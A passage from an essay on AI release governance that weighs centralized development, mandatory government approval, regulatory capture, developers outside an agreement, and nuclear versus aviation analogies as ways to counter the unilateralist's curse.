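Another way to avoid the unilateralist's curse is to have only one developer. Hastings-Woodhouse describes safeguards for a centralized project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or refuse plans to train new models or expand their permissions. At each checkpoint, the project would need a positive argument that continuing was safe. Both managers and technical staff could start an emergency pause.

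This would give the approvers more power than any AI company's outside reviewers have now, and it would make stopping easier than continuing. But everyone would depend on one board's judgment, and a government with the only advanced AI system could become dangerously powerful even if the system worked as intended.

If several governments ran the project together, none would have exclusive control. They would have to agree on a voting rule, the problem that defeated the Multilateral Force. If a majority could decide, a country could be partly responsible for a model it had tried to stop, and a country that paid for most of the computers would probably demand a veto.

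The governments would also have to close or restrict their own companies' frontier projects. Otherwise the joint project would only add another developer that could make a harmful release. Since members could copy a finished model, they would need to divide control of the weights, perhaps by giving each country a share of the encryption key.

### Deadlock, political misuse and capture

The most obvious objection to mandatory approval is delay. Sexton supports such a requirement but acknowledges that developers release models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide. A slow regulator could keep a useful medical model from patients or leave defenders without a tool that finds software flaws.

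De Mooy's deadlines address part of this objection, and a majority rule would avoid the deadlocks that unanimity causes. Executive Order 14409 also allows the government and a developer to choose trusted partners who receive a model early, so hospitals and banks could use it to strengthen their systems while the wider review continued. But the government and developers have to choose those partners fairly, and the present list gives reason to doubt that they will.

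The Fable episode makes political misuse easy to imagine. Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and faced no such order, while Anthropic had fallen out with the Department of War. He does not show that politics caused the difference, but without published criteria, nobody outside the government can rule it out.

Defenders of mandatory approval reply that this power would remain even without a new law. The government used existing export controls in June and could do so again. A law could at least require evidence, equal treatment and a right of appeal. It would offer weaker protection, though, if the final decision stayed with the secretary of commerce, whom the president can dismiss.

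Regulators can also come to serve the companies they oversee. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would pay their own auditors, who might fear losing business if they reported bad news. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says he thinks many AI executives sincerely believe their warnings, but he notes that their companies are vulnerable to cheaper competitors. Expensive safety rules could protect the companies from those competitors.

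A company's financial interest in a rule is a good reason to examine its details closely, though it does not make the rule wrong. The government could assign auditors to companies and pay the auditors from a fee on all large developers, so that no auditor depended on pleasing one client. It could also exempt models well below the frontier, so that small companies would not pay for reviews designed for much larger ones.

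### Developers outside the agreement

An approval rule does not bind developers outside its jurisdiction. Many of the cheaper competitors are Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, and Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If an American regulator blocked a dangerous model for a year, a foreign developer might publish a similar one in the meantime.

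The earlier example gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose there is a sixth developer, also with a 10 per cent chance of judging a harmful release safe. If all six may act alone, the chance of a harmful release is 47 per cent. If the first five accept a majority vote and the sixth does not, the chance falls to 11 per cent. The agreement removes most of the risk, and almost all of what remains comes from the developer outside it.

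An agreement reduces the risk less if the outsider is careless. If the outsider had a 50 per cent chance of misjudging a harmful release, it alone would keep the total risk at about 50 per cent, compared with 70 per cent without any agreement. The participants would bear all the delay but remove less than a third of the risk. This strengthens the case for an agreement with China, and for protecting model weights and controlling chip exports until there is one.

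Even a four-month lead gives software companies time to repair flaws that a new model can find, and governments time to prepare for abilities they cannot keep from spreading. An approval rule that only delays a dangerous release may therefore be justified if companies and governments use the time.

### Is unilateral action usually good?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* challenges the idea that acting without the group's consent is especially harmful. Bostrom and colleagues had conceded that history does not clearly support their view. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Scientists and dissidents have often made progress by ignoring their contemporaries.

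Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that earlier societies strongly discouraged independent action, so a bias in favour of it may have brought them closer to the right balance. Customers and investors, however, reward AI companies for releasing a better model first, which adds to the unilateralist's curse instead of offsetting it. The objection is much stronger when someone wants to publish a warning about a model, so an approval rule for releases should not let companies or officials veto whistleblowers' warnings.

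### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Critics of the nuclear analogy, such as Klyman and Piliero, emphasise that AI is a general technology with many peaceful uses and is mostly in private hands. Even people who want mandatory approval often prefer other comparisons. Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if companies design them badly. De Mooy uses export controls on encryption as a precedent. Governments published the key length at which those controls applied, so companies knew their obligations, but officials kept their assessment methods secret.

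Aviation is a better guide than nuclear weapons for most hosted releases. A regulator tests an aircraft design, lets the public use it, and can ground it if a fault appears. Airliners are meant for routine use, unlike nuclear weapons, which stay locked except in a national emergency. The nuclear comparison is more useful for protecting model weights from theft and for deciding whether to publish them, because in those cases one person's act can have consequences that no regulator can reverse.

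But the aviation model also has a weakness. AI evaluators have far less experience to draw on than aircraft inspectors, who have decades of crashes and well-understood physics to guide them. Sexton wants a mandatory decision but warns that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact".
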